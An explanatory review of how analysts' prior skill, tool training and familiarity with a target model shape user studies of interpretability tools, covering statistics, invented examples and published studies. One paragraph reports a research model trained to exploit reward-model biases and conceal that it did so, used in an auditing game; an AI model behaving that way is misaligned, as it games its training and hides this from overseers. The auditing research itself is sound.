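# How analysts' skill, tool training and practice affect user studies of interpretability tools

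## What a user study of an interpretability tool measures

An interpretability tool is a method, usually implemented in software, that helps people work out why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. A neural network computes its outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why it produced a particular output just by reading those numbers. User studies test a tool by giving it to *analysts*, the people (or, in some recent studies, AI agents) who use it to explain, debug or audit a *target model*. The researchers compare these analysts' results with those of others who did the same task without the tool.

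The difference between the two groups depends on both the tool and the analysts. Some analysts already know a lot about models, some have practised with the tool for weeks, and some have worked with the target model before. A tool may help one kind of analyst a lot and slow another down, and an average over all analysts hides this.

### The tools

A saliency map scores each part of an input for its relevance to the model's output. The scores usually appear as a heat map for images (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*) and as highlighted words for text.

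The logit lens and activation patching both work on a language model's internal states. The model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each word or piece of a word. Normally the model converts only the last layer's activation into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, so the analyst can see which words each intermediate activation is closest to. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in the city of". If copying in an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that activation was enough to produce the difference between the two answers,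 at least for this pair of prompts.

Sparse autoencoders address a different obstacle, which is that a language model encodes more *features* (patterns of activity that a person can interpret) than it has dimensions. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a feature therefore tends to spread over many neurons, and inspecting one neuron at a time reveals little. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features, which people or other models can label in plain words. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and found that differences in design assumptions, evaluation aims and experimental settings make it hard to conclude how well this works in practice.

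### A typical study

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a user study with all the usual parts. The target models were image classifiers for dog breeds. Some were sound, and others had learned to predict one class from an artefact that the researchers had added to that class's training images. To confirm which models relied on the artefact, the researchers added it to clean images and measured how often the prediction changed to that class. They classed a model as faulty if the rate was above 85% and as sound if it was below 10%.

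The 200 analysts rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment. They saw one of three kinds of explanation: a saliency method, a method that tests how much the model's prediction of a class depends on a concept the analyst names (TCAV), or a ranking of the most influential training images. In a fourth condition, they saw only the model's predictions. A useful tool should lower the rating of a faulty model.

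Other studies give analysts different tasks. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) describe four from earlier work: say what is wrong with a model and whether to trust it, pick the sound model out of a pair, suggest changes that improve a faulty model, or find the corrupted training examples. They also call for a measure of speed. They point out that most studies make the search too easy by showing analysts only the examples where the fault appears. In one of their test sets, fewer than 3.3% of the examples would reveal the fault.

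The target can also have a hidden behaviour instead of a bug. Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then had four teams of researchers investigate it. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders. The model exploited systematic biases in reward models, the scoring models that guide a chatbot's training, and concealed that it did so, according to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who released a public copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

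The condition without the tool matters because participants may reach the right answer from other information. In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and saw each model's predictions next to its saliency maps. They rejected a model that had trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2 out of 5. The reasons they gave overwhelmingly concerned the predictions, so they would probably have rejected the model without any maps.

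The rest of this section uses an invented study as an example. A company has a classifier that marks customer messages as urgent or not, and researchers plant 20 faults in it (for instance, one makes it mark every message with an invoice number as urgent). Forty analysts each get an hour to find as many faults as they can. Twenty have a saliency tool that highlights the words behind each decision, and the other twenty see only messages and predictions. The group with the tool finds 9 faults on average, and the group without it finds 7.

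### Real tasks and simplified tasks

The study's designers must decide who the forty analysts should be. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, introduced the field's standard terms for this choice. *Application-grounded* evaluation has real users do a real task or a shortened version of it, such as doctors diagnosing patients or the company's engineers debugging the message classifier. *Human-grounded* evaluation keeps the essence of the task but simplifies it enough for lay people, who are cheaper and easier to recruit. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and scores explanations by a formal proxy such as sparsity.

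Application-grounded studies come closest to answering what a buyer or safety team would ask, but they are scarce. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) calls them rare in language processing because they take a long time and apply to only one use. In computer security, *SoK* (2022), a review of explainable machine learning, found user studies of any kind in only 14% of the literature, with a median of 8 participants. Recruiting professional users doesn't make a study fully realistic. The fraud analysts in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) tried to be fast and precise, but said that at work their managers often tell them what to aim for.

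The choice between these categories also determines, often unintentionally, what kind of analyst the result describes. Lay people on a simplified task usually have little relevant skill, a few minutes of training on the tool and no experience with the model. The company's engineers may have plenty of all three. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose, as a hypothesis to test, that user expertise is one of the factors that affect which explanations work.

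### Tool value as a function of the analyst

*Tool value* is analysts' average result with the tool minus the average result of comparable analysts without it, on the same task. In the invented study it is 9 − 7 = 2 faults. Some papers call this difference *uplift*. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much three tools improved an AI agent's predictions of a model's behaviour over those of an agent that saw only the transcript, and found no uplift from any of them.

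Three characteristics of the analyst can change tool value. *Prior skill* is the relevant knowledge and ability that the analyst has before the study begins. *Tool familiarity* is how much training and practice the analyst has had on the tool under test. *Target familiarity* is what the analyst already knows of this particular target model's behaviour. Write $s$, $t$ and $m$ for the three, and $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ for an analyst's score with and without the tool. Then

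$$V(s,t,m) = \mathbb{E}[Y_1 \mid s,t,m] - \mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid s,m].$$

The second term omits tool familiarity because practice with a tool should not affect the score of someone who doesn't have it. If the training also teaches debugging in general, this assumption fails, and the group without the tool needs the same general lessons for a fair comparison. Prior skill and target familiarity appear in both terms, so they can raise both scores and leave tool value higher, lower or unchanged.

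Here are some invented values for the message classifier, in faults found out of 20:

| Analysts | Without tool | With tool | Tool value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, an afternoon of practice with the tool | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Experienced debuggers, an afternoon of practice | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| Experienced debuggers, a ten-minute video | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Experienced and practised, with a hunch about the faults | 11 | 16 | +5 |
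| Experienced and practised, a year of maintaining the classifier | 17 | 18 | +1 |

The novices see the highlighted words but don't know what to test next, so they gain little. The experienced debuggers treat a highlighted invoice number as a possible cause and edit the message to check. The opposite result is just as easy to imagine. If the tool pointed directly at the fault, it would help novices most, because the experienced debuggers would have found the fault anyway.

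Experienced people who have only watched a ten-minute video do worse with the tool than without it, because they spend much of the hour learning to read it. Some researchers guard against this. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), ten machine-learning practitioners took a tutorial that checked their understanding of the tool before they used it on a model. Participants can also become more familiar with a tool during a study. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) reports that crime analysts spent less time on one of their tool's displays in later sessions, partly because they had got used to the tool and partly because the first case was more complex.

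In the last two rows, familiarity with the target can make the tool more or less useful. An analyst with a hunch has an idea where to point the tool, but one who has maintained the target for a year has already found most of its faults, so the tool can add little.

There is some evidence that the same tool can look ineffective or useful depending on what the analysts know. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues told some participants, chosen at random, that the model might rely on spurious signals. The warning gave them a little of the knowledge that longer work with a model could bring. Participants who saw only predictions gave a faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5, with or without the warning. With TCAV, the median was 3 without the warning and 2 with it, and the researchers concluded that only the warned TCAV users rejected the faulty model. For the other two tools, the median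 was 3 either way. The size of the effect is uncertain because these are medians on a coarse scale, and the warned participants without a tool even rated the faulty model above the sound one.

A published result usually gives one number for the whole sample. If a share $p_k$ of the analysts belongs to kind $k$, and both groups have the same mix, that number estimates

$$\bar V = \sum_k p_k\, V(s_k,t_k,m_k).$$

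The invented study's value of 2 is the average for 20 novices (+1) and 20 experienced debuggers (+3), all with an afternoon of practice. The same tool would score 1.4 with 80% novices and 2.6 with 80% experienced debuggers. Each figure is correct for its own mix of participants. Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants, including 30 machine-learning researchers and 52 people with no familiarity with machine learning, and their main results give one median per condition for the whole group.

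### Statistical terms

*Random assignment* means that chance decides which analysts get the tool. Without it, keener or more skilled people might choose the tool, and their advantage would be mistaken for an effect of the tool. But chance balances the groups only on average. Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 non-experts to their own interface or to Transformer Explainer, an established teaching tool, and the Transformer Explainer group was still noticeably more interested in learning about AI. For the invented study, suppose the researchers draw lots separately among novices and among experienced debuggers, so that ten of each get the tool.

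In a *between-subject design*, each analyst works in one condition, and the researchers compare groups. In a *within-subject design*, each analyst works in every condition, and the researchers compare each analyst's results across conditions. This takes fewer people, but experience from one condition can carry over into the next. Researchers can also get more results from a small sample by having each analyst repeat the task. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), six computer science graduate students each debugged four combinations of dataset and model, so the 24 results still reflect the skills of six people.

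A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that shows how uncertain the estimate is. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. Lincroft and colleagues found that users of their interface answered 1.22 fewer of 13 knowledge questions correctly than users of Transformer Explainer, with an interval from −2.78 to 0.34. This is a difference between two tools, so it isn't a tool value in the sense above. The interval includes both zero and a sizeable advantage for Transformer Explainer, so they were right to claim neither a difference nor equivalence.

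*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects a real effect of a given size. The same study had 80% power to detect a difference of 2.20 questions, so it could easily miss a smaller one. In the invented study, suppose scores vary within each kind of analyst with a standard deviation of 2.5 faults. With 40 analysts, the interval for tool value then runs from about 0.4 to 3.6 faults, and the smallest effect the study could detect with 80% power is about 2.3 faults. With 8 analysts of one kind, the median sample size in the security literature, the smallest detectable effect would be about 6 faults, three times the tool value of 2.

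In these studies, an *interaction* is a difference in tool value between kinds of analyst. Here, the difference between experienced debuggers and novices is 3 − 1 = 2 faults. This is as large as the overall tool value but much harder to establish, because it is a difference between two differences, each estimated from only half the sample. Its standard error is twice that of the overall value, and its interval runs from about −1.2 to 5.2. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the overall value would require four times as many analysts, 160 instead of 40. A small study that finds no significant difference between novices and experts is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

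A *ceiling effect* occurs when scores are too close to the maximum to reveal real differences. If the researchers had planted easier faults, the experienced debuggers might have found 19 of 20 without help. The tool could then raise their score by at most one, however much it sped up their work, while novices who found 8 without help could gain up to 12. The easier test would make the tool seem to help novices more.

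## What analyst skill consists of and how studies measure it

Analysts draw on several kinds of skill, and someone strong in one may be weak in another. The invented study treats prior skill as a single scale when it sorts its analysts into novices and experienced debuggers. Researchers who want to know whom a tool helps have to decide which kind of skill to measure and how.

### Kinds of skill

*Machine learning knowledge* covers how models train and tend to fail. An analyst with this knowledge will soon suspect that the message classifier has picked up an accidental pattern from its training data.

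*Experience with interpretability methods* means knowing what a method's output does and doesn't show. Lincroft and colleagues give an example from activation patching. When a patch leaves the output unchanged, a researcher learns from that and revises the setup, but a beginner can't tell whether the result is informative or was caused by a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool. This experience is broader than tool familiarity, which concerns only the tool under test.

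*Programming* lets an analyst check a suspicion on a thousand messages instead of five. *Subject knowledge* is knowledge of the model's subject matter, here customer messages and which of them are really urgent. It differs from target familiarity because someone can know the messages well without knowing what this particular classifier does with them.

*Experimental design* is skill in choosing informative comparisons, such as deleting only the invoice number from a message, and in judging how many results justify a general claim. Lack of this skill was the main obstacle in a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran before they built their interface. Thirteen philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine learning research, used the logit lens to study questions of their own. Nine of the ten who completed the exercise found signs of potentially interesting behaviour in the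 model, but they struggled to draw general conclusions from them. One student produced too many variants of a prompt to read them all. Weak programming skills probably contributed to these difficulties, since the students had to work in Python. The group was also small and came from one discipline.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) divides expertise more generally, into three types of knowledge. *Formal* knowledge is theory that people learn through education, *instrumental* knowledge is the ability to apply it with tools, and *personal* knowledge comes from experience and is hard to write down. A person can have each type in three contexts: machine learning, the data domain (what the model's data are about), and the *milieu* (the physical and social surroundings in which people use the model). In machine learning, for instance, the mathematics of training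 is formal knowledge, familiarity with software toolkits is instrumental, and a feel for which settings tend to work is personal.

One objection to the usual scale from novice to expert is that it counts mainly theoretical learning and ignores how skills transfer. Research cited to support this objection found that medical practitioners wanted a primer on AI but could already list test cases for an AI assistant and understood that its output would not be perfect. They drew on their training and their knowledge of other clinical technology.

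Two people who might join the invented study show how far the kinds can come apart:

| Kind of skill | Customer support supervisor, 12 years in the job | Machine learning engineer, hired last month |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning knowledge | None | Strong |
| Interpretability methods | None | Has used saliency maps |
| Programming | None | Strong |
| Subject knowledge | Strong | Almost none |
| Experimental design | Some, from tracing the causes of complaints | Some, from testing models |

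A study of "experts" could recruit either the supervisor or the engineer. The supervisor would see that a routine invoice query isn't urgent, and the engineer would know how to test whether the invoice number caused the error. If the tool highlights the number, it gives the supervisor a lead she might never have found herself, while the engineer might have found it with a short script. If the model read legal contracts instead, most of the engineer's skills would still apply, but the supervisor's main skill would not.

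### Titles, years, self-ratings and tests

Researchers can ask analysts for their job title or years of experience, have them rate themselves, give them test questions, or use a questionnaire already checked against performance. Job titles are the easiest to collect, but one title can cover different kinds of people. Suresh and colleagues point out that the label "model consumer" fits both a doctor and a patient, who probably need different explanations.

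In programming research, Feigenspan, Kästner and colleagues reviewed 161 papers from 2001 to 2010 for *Measuring Programming Experience* to see how researchers had measured participants' experience. Years of programming was the most common measure (47 papers), followed by education (19) and self-rating (12). In 39 papers the researchers said they had measured experience but didn't explain how, and in 45 they didn't mention it.

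Feigenspan and colleagues then turned the common measures into a questionnaire and gave it to 128 students at three German universities. The students had 40 minutes for ten tasks, most of which asked what a piece of Java code would print. A stepwise statistical search picked two of 18 answers as indicators of performance: students' ratings of their experience compared with their classmates, and of their experience in logic programming, a specialised style of programming. The second may be partly luck, since a search through 18 answers can easily turn up an accidental match. The first makes sense, but it relies on everyone having similar classmates. If the supervisor and the engineer each compared themselves with their colleagues, their answers would mean different things. Researchers can download the questionnaire, tasks and data from Siegmund's project page *Measuring Programming Experience*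 (Siegmund is Feigenspan's later name).

Years of experience seem to be a weaker guide to skill than self-ratings. DX's *Does Experience Matter?*, a newsletter summary of research at Saarland University, reports that years of experience correlated only slightly with how quickly and correctly developers solved coding tasks, and that self-ratings were more predictive.

Test questions are harder to bluff, but each one covers very little. Someone guessing has a 25% chance of getting one four-option question right and about a 1.6% chance of getting three right. Even three good questions about machine learning don't test subject knowledge or experimental design.

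### How two explanation studies measured skill

In their 2020 study of saliency maps, Adebayo and colleagues asked participants to rate their own machine learning expertise and also tested it. They recruited the 54 participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some machine learning experience. The main text mentions three verification questions. The appendix also describes a simple question about regularization, a way of discouraging a model from fitting its training data too closely.

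Participants mostly judged the models by their predictions. They were less certain about a model that had learned to recognise each dog breed by the photograph's background. Median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 out of 5 for the three saliency methods, and some participants would still have recommended the model for sale.

The skill checks don't help much in interpreting this result, because the statistical tests compared saliency methods, not kinds of participant. The checks also covered machine learning, but the most important skill may have been telling dog breeds apart, since anyone who can do that can spot a wrong prediction without a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues caution that the result might be due to the dog breed task, and that people might behave differently on a subject they know nothing about.

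In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) measured experience with interpretability methods separately. They asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict, for each of 40 images, whether a model would label it "zebra". One group saw no explanations and had a mean accuracy of 0.69. A second group saw global explanations, which show how much the model relies on concepts such as stripes when all zebra images are considered, and averaged 0.65. A third also saw local explanations, which show the same for the individual image, and averaged 0.82. Global explanations alone therefore didn't help, but the two together had a tool value of 0.13.

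Participants described their interpretability experience when they signed up, and the researchers scored the answers from 0 to 3:

| Score | Experience with interpretability methods |
|---|---|
| 0 | Has not heard of them |
| 1 | Has read about them |
| 2 | Has implemented some |
| 3 | Has researched the field and implemented some |

This question is quick to answer, but it mixes formal and instrumental knowledge. A theorist who has published on interpretability without implementing anything has to choose 1, the same rating as someone who has read a blog post.

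The average scores were 1.8 in the group without explanations, 1.5 with global explanations and 1.1 with both. Schrouff and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups, but with standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.5 in groups of 27 and 23, the gap between 1.8 and 1.1 is about 3.5 times its standard error, which would normally count as significant. The most accurate group had the least experience, so if experience helps at this task, the true benefit of the explanations is larger than 0.13. The groups were much closer in average years of machine learning (5.9, 7.0 and 6.2), so anyone who checked only years would have missed the imbalance.

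Even the number of participants in a simple category can be unclear. The paper's main text reports 38 researchers among the 78 participants, but the supplement reports 30.

### When self-reports go wrong

Self-reports can be dishonest as well as inaccurate. Lincroft and colleagues wanted people with no formal AI background for their comparison of two teaching tools. They paid $12 to those who completed the study and $0.14 to those who failed the screening questions. Four people submitted the survey repeatedly, changing their stated background until they passed. The researchers excluded them, along with two others. Putting all six back cut the estimated gap between the tools from 1.22 questions to 0.54. The number of people who lied may be higher than four, because someone who guessed the wanted answer and lied the first time would have had no need to resubmit.

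Honest participants can also misjudge their own knowledge. The 61 remaining participants took the knowledge test, then rated how well they could explain each of nine topics from it. Average self-rating correlated with test score at 0.44 in one group and 0.52 in the other, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The 95% intervals are wide, from 0.06 to 0.75 and from 0.21 to 0.74. Participants had just answered questions on the same topics, which should have helped them rate themselves accurately. Most studies that use self-ratings to measure prior skill ask for them before any such test.

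The nine ratings did agree closely with each other (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.95). People can be consistently wrong about themselves, so a high alpha doesn't prove that a scale is good, though researchers sometimes cite it as proof. Fifteen of the 61 people gave the same rating for all nine topics, which also makes a scale look consistent.

### How noise hides a real effect

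An inaccurate skill measure doesn't bias the estimate of overall tool value, because random assignment doesn't depend on it. But it does make the tool's value to different kinds of analyst look more similar than it is. In the invented study, the tool is worth 3 faults to experienced debuggers and 1 to novices. Suppose 20% of the people in each group belong in the other. The measured tool value is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 for "experienced" analysts and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for "novices", a difference of 1.2 faults instead of the real 2.

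The same happens when skill is a score. Let $S$ be an analyst's true skill and $X = S + E$ the measured score, where $E$ is random error unrelated to skill. If tool value rises by $\beta$ faults for each point of true skill, then a regression on the measured score will on average find a slope of about

$$\beta \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}.$$

The fraction is the measure's *reliability*, the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people. Suppose true skill and measurement error each have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each point of true skill adds 0.5 faults to tool value. Both variances are 4, so reliability is 4/8 and the estimated slope is 0.25, half the true value. An analyst who scores 4 points above average has, on average, true skill only 2 points above it. The other 2 points are measurement error, which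 doesn't affect tool value.

Noise in the skill measure also makes the effect harder to detect. With 160 analysts, and scores that vary by 2.5 faults among people of equal skill, a study with a perfect skill measure would have about a 72% chance of finding the effect. If half the measure's variance is noise, the chance is at most 43%. A researcher could then easily conclude that skill makes no difference to how much people gain from the tool.

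Self-ratings may be noisier than in this example. The knowledge test of Lincroft and colleagues had an estimated reliability of 0.756. If the errors in the test and the self-ratings are independent, the correlations of 0.44 and 0.52 imply self-rating reliabilities of roughly 0.26 and 0.36 (the squared correlation divided by 0.756). The estimated slope would then be about a quarter to a third of the true one. This calculation is rough because the intervals are wide, but it is a good reason to add a short knowledge test to any study that compares experts with novices.

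### Why skill differences are hard to interpret

Better measurement doesn't solve every problem, because researchers can't randomly assign skill. They can randomly assign the tool among experienced debuggers and among novices, so the experienced group's gain of 3 faults and the novices' gain of 1 are both effects of the tool. But the two groups may also differ in age, motivation or pay, so experience may not explain the difference between their gains.

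Suppose the experienced debuggers are employees who will have to fix any faults they miss, while the novices are outsiders paid a flat fee. The employees may benefit more from the tool only because they read its instructions more carefully. If so, teaching the novices to debug would not increase their benefit from the tool, but paying them for each fault they find might increase it a lot.

Researchers can reduce the problem by paying everyone on the same terms, recording age and motivation, and comparing experts with similar novices. These steps account only for differences the researchers thought to record, and only partly for those they measured badly. A stronger approach is to randomly assign some training, for example by teaching debugging to half of the novices before the study. The 2022 dog breed study did something similar with knowledge of the model by warning participants about spurious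 signals. But a short course can't reproduce ten years of experience, so such an experiment tests only the early stages of becoming an expert.

If a company wants to give the tool to its own experienced debuggers, it only needs to know that people like them find about 3 more faults with it, whatever the reason. But if it plans to hire novices and train them, it needs to know whether the skill itself causes the larger gain.

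## How results differ between novices and experts

Whether experts score higher than novices is a separate question from whether a tool helps them more. Suppose analysts have to find the causes of a model's errors. Without a tool, novices find 30% of the causes and experts find 70%. With a tool that describes each error in plain language, novices find 50% and experts find 72%. Experts still score higher, but the tool raises the novices' score by 20 percentage points and the experts' by only 2.

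Suppose a tool draws a dense diagram of the model's internal states that experts can read but novices can't. Experts find 85% of the causes with the tool, 15 points more than without it. Novices find 30% either way, and they might even do a few points worse with the tool if they waste time on it.

Which tool looks better depends on the mix of analysts in the study. If 80% of the analysts are novices, the plain-language tool's measured value is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2 = 16.4 points. If only 20% are novices, its measured value is 5.6 points.

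| Tool | Value to novices | Value to experts | Average, 80% novices | Average, 20% novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language descriptions | +20 | +2 | +16.4 | +5.6 |
| Dense diagram | 0 | +15 | +3.0 | +12.0 |

A team would conclude that the plain-language tool is far better if it recruited mostly students, and the opposite if it recruited mostly engineers. The tools tie when about 39% of analysts are novices.

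The two claims are linked by simple arithmetic. Let $G_1$ be the experts' lead over novices when everyone has the tool, and $G_0$ their lead when nobody has it. Then

$$V_{\text{experts}} - V_{\text{novices}} = G_1 - G_0.$$

With the plain-language tool, experts' lead over novices shrinks from 40 points to 22. The difference in tool value is therefore −18, which is the experts' gain of 2 points minus the novices' gain of 20. A study that gives everyone the tool measures only $G_1$, the lead with the tool, so a 22-point lead could mean that the tool closed much of a large gap or that it created the gap.

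The unit of measurement can also create or remove a difference between novices and experts. Suppose a tool raises the share of causes that novices find from 40% to 60%, and the share that experts find from 85% to 90%. Novices gain four times as many percentage points, but both groups miss a third fewer causes than before: novices go from missing 60% to 40%, and experts from 15% to 10%. Percentage points are the better measure for estimating how many extra causes a team will find, while the reduction in misses may be more useful to someone who cares about how many causes go unfound. Researchers should choose the measure before seeing the data.

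### How many analysts it takes to compare gains

In the invented study of the message classifier, an interaction as large as tool value took four times as many analysts to measure. Smaller interactions take many more, because halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it. If $V$ is tool value, $I$ is the interaction and the groups are equal in size, then

$$\frac{N_{\text{interaction}}}{N_{\text{tool value}}} = 4\left(\frac{V}{I}\right)^2.$$

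An interaction half as large as tool value therefore needs sixteen times the sample.

The invented study would need about 50 analysts for an 80% chance of detecting the tool's value of 2 faults. It would need about 200 to detect an interaction of 2 faults, and nearly 800 to detect an interaction of 1 fault. An interaction of 1 fault is quite plausible, since it would occur if the tool were worth 2.5 faults to experienced debuggers and 1.5 to novices.

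Experts are also harder to recruit, so the groups are often unequal. If experts make up 20% of the sample instead of half, the study needs 56% more people to compare the groups with the same precision. Adding novices helps only up to a point. With 8 experts, four of whom have the tool, the 95% interval for the tool's value to experts extends about 3.5 faults on either side of the estimate, however many novices take part.

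Researchers with small samples who test novices and experts separately may wrongly conclude that a tool helps only one group. In the invented study, the 20 experienced debuggers find 3 more faults with the tool on average, which is statistically significant (p is about 0.015), and the 20 novices find 1 more, which isn't (p is about 0.4). But the difference between the two gains is 2 faults with a standard error of about 1.6, which isn't significant either (p is about 0.2). The data are compatible with a tool that helps both groups equally.

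### ELIA and the missing baseline

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes ELIA, a web application that presents analyses of a language model's internals to non-specialists. One of its three pages shows which input words influenced the output. Another compares the prompt with the model's internal representations of known tasks, such as translation. The third traces a path through the model's features from input to output. A separate AI model writes a plain-language explanation of each chart.

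Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried all three pages in sessions of about an hour. Most had novice or intermediate experience with language models. They answered three multiple-choice questions on each page. Novices averaged 0.95, intermediates 0.98 and experts 1.00. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the system reduced barriers to comprehension across experience levels.

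These scores are close to the maximum. On nine questions, an average of 0.95 means roughly one wrong answer for every two novices. Experts could not have scored more than 0.05 higher, however much better they understood the charts. The interviews suggest that the questions did not test what people found hard. Participants often felt overwhelmed by the charts, found heat maps confusing and frequently relied on the facilitator for context, yet almost all of them answered nearly every question correctly.

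The correlation is also very uncertain. With 18 participants, its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so experience might make no difference or a large one. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of this size would have only about a 22% chance of detecting it, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 85 participants. The small differences observed are in the order one would expect if experience helps.

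Even with harder questions and more students, the study couldn't show that ELIA narrowed the gap between experts and novices, because nobody measured the gap without ELIA. Experts led novices by 0.05 with ELIA ($G_1$), but the study gives no value for their lead without it ($G_0$). If experts would have scored 0.95 and novices 0.60 with only the raw charts, ELIA removed most of a large gap, but if novices would have scored 0.94, there was hardly any gap to remove.

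Eidt and Feldhus have reason to expect a large gap, since research they cite found that non-experts often could not understand the raw output of such methods. But computer science undergraduates are not typical non-experts, and multiple-choice questions may need less understanding than an open investigation. A better test would show the charts to everyone and the generated explanations to a random half. The study supports only the smaller claim that students with little experience of language models can answer basic questions about these analyses when they have ELIA and a facilitator to ask.

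### A task nobody can do without the tool

Comparing novices' and experts' scores with a tool is more informative if both groups would do equally badly without it. This was roughly true in an older study of image classifiers by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They tested *feature visualizations*, synthetic images that an algorithm generates to activate one component of a network as strongly as possible. Participants looked at several of these images and chose which of two new photographs would also activate the component strongly. For comparison, participants also did the task with real photographs in place of the synthetic images.

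In the first experiment, ten participants were 82% accurate with synthetic reference images and 92% accurate with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. Without any reference images, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In a second experiment with 23 participants, Borowski and colleagues compared experts with lay people. Participants counted as experts if they knew feature visualization or at least the type of network. The researchers expected experts to do better but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). Both groups did better with photographs than with synthetic images.

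Expertise helps little in guessing what an unlabelled component responds to, so $G_0$ should be close to zero. Similar scores with the images then imply that the tool helps novices and experts about equally, a stronger conclusion than the ELIA scores support. The similar scores are still far from proving that the benefit is equal. Even if the 23 participants were split evenly between the groups, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, about 1.2 times the standard deviation between participants.

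The task also limits how far the finding extends. Most adults are good at matching visual patterns, and Borowski and colleagues chose images with extreme activations to see the best performance people could reach. An analyst debugging a network has to decide which of its many components to inspect and what to do next. Those decisions depend more on machine learning knowledge and on experimental design, which was the skill the philosophy students in the logit lens workshop lacked most.

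### Familiar and unfamiliar numerals

Subject knowledge can matter a great deal even in a simple visual task. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) asked 96 native English speakers, recruited online, to judge an image classifier's decisions. Half of the images showed handwritten Arabic numerals, which everyone had read since childhood, and half showed numerals in the Kannada script from southern India. Participants saw a typical example of each numeral before they began, and every decision came with three similar training images as an explanation. The classifier was right on 12 images and wrong on 9 in each script.

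| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions that participants accepted | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors that participants spotted | 77% | 43% |
| Average time on a correct decision | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Average time on an error | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

Participants missed many more errors in the script they didn't know, although they spent just as long on them. The percentages seem to leave out neutral ratings. Ninety-six people each judged 12 correct decisions per script, for a total of 1,152 judgements, but Ford and Keane count 1,144 for Arabic numerals and 1,097 for Kannada. If they also left out neutral ratings of errors, the remaining ratings of Kannada errors were wrong more often than right.

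Because each person judged both scripts, differences in age, pay or motivation between experts and novices can't explain the result, but differences between the scripts might. Ford and Keane matched the images with a standard measure of similarity, but some Kannada numerals could still be harder to tell apart, even for people who read them daily. Repeating the experiment with Kannada readers would show whether they are.

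Every participant saw the explanations, so the study measures the effect of subject knowledge, not the value of the tool. Ford and Keane report a very strong interaction, but it is between the script and whether the classifier was right. They also write that the explanations didn't improve people's ability to spot errors in Kannada, which they couldn't test without a group that saw no explanations. An earlier experiment they describe had such a group, for Arabic numerals only. In that experiment, people who saw explanations judged the classifier's errors to be less wrong than people who didn't. Nobody has shown that the same happens with an unfamiliar script, but if it does, these explanations may do the most harm to the people who already miss the most errors.

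### Experts can reject bad help

A tool can help novices by supplying knowledge they lack, but it can also mislead them because they need that knowledge to notice when its output is wrong. Ford and Keane cite two experiments on trust that fit this pattern. Nourani, King and Ragan found that novices overestimated a system's accuracy even after seeing it make several mistakes, whereas experts trusted it less if they saw its mistakes early. Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf found that explanations raised trust among domain experts but not among others. The second result is an interaction between explanations and expertise, but more trust improves results only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

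In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) measured performance instead of trust. Participants played Quizbowl, a trivia game that reveals each question word by word, with the hardest clues first. Players can interrupt at any point to answer, gaining ten points if they are right and losing five if they are wrong. A computer teammate showed its best guesses with scores, highlighted important words in the question, and displayed the stored texts that supported its top guess. The researchers varied which of these kinds of help players saw and compared Quizbowl enthusiasts with novices from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

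Experts knew enough to overrule the computer when it was wrong. Novices, whom Feng and Boyd-Graber describe as "too trusting", answered more aggressively with its help but were worse at telling good suggestions from misleading ones.

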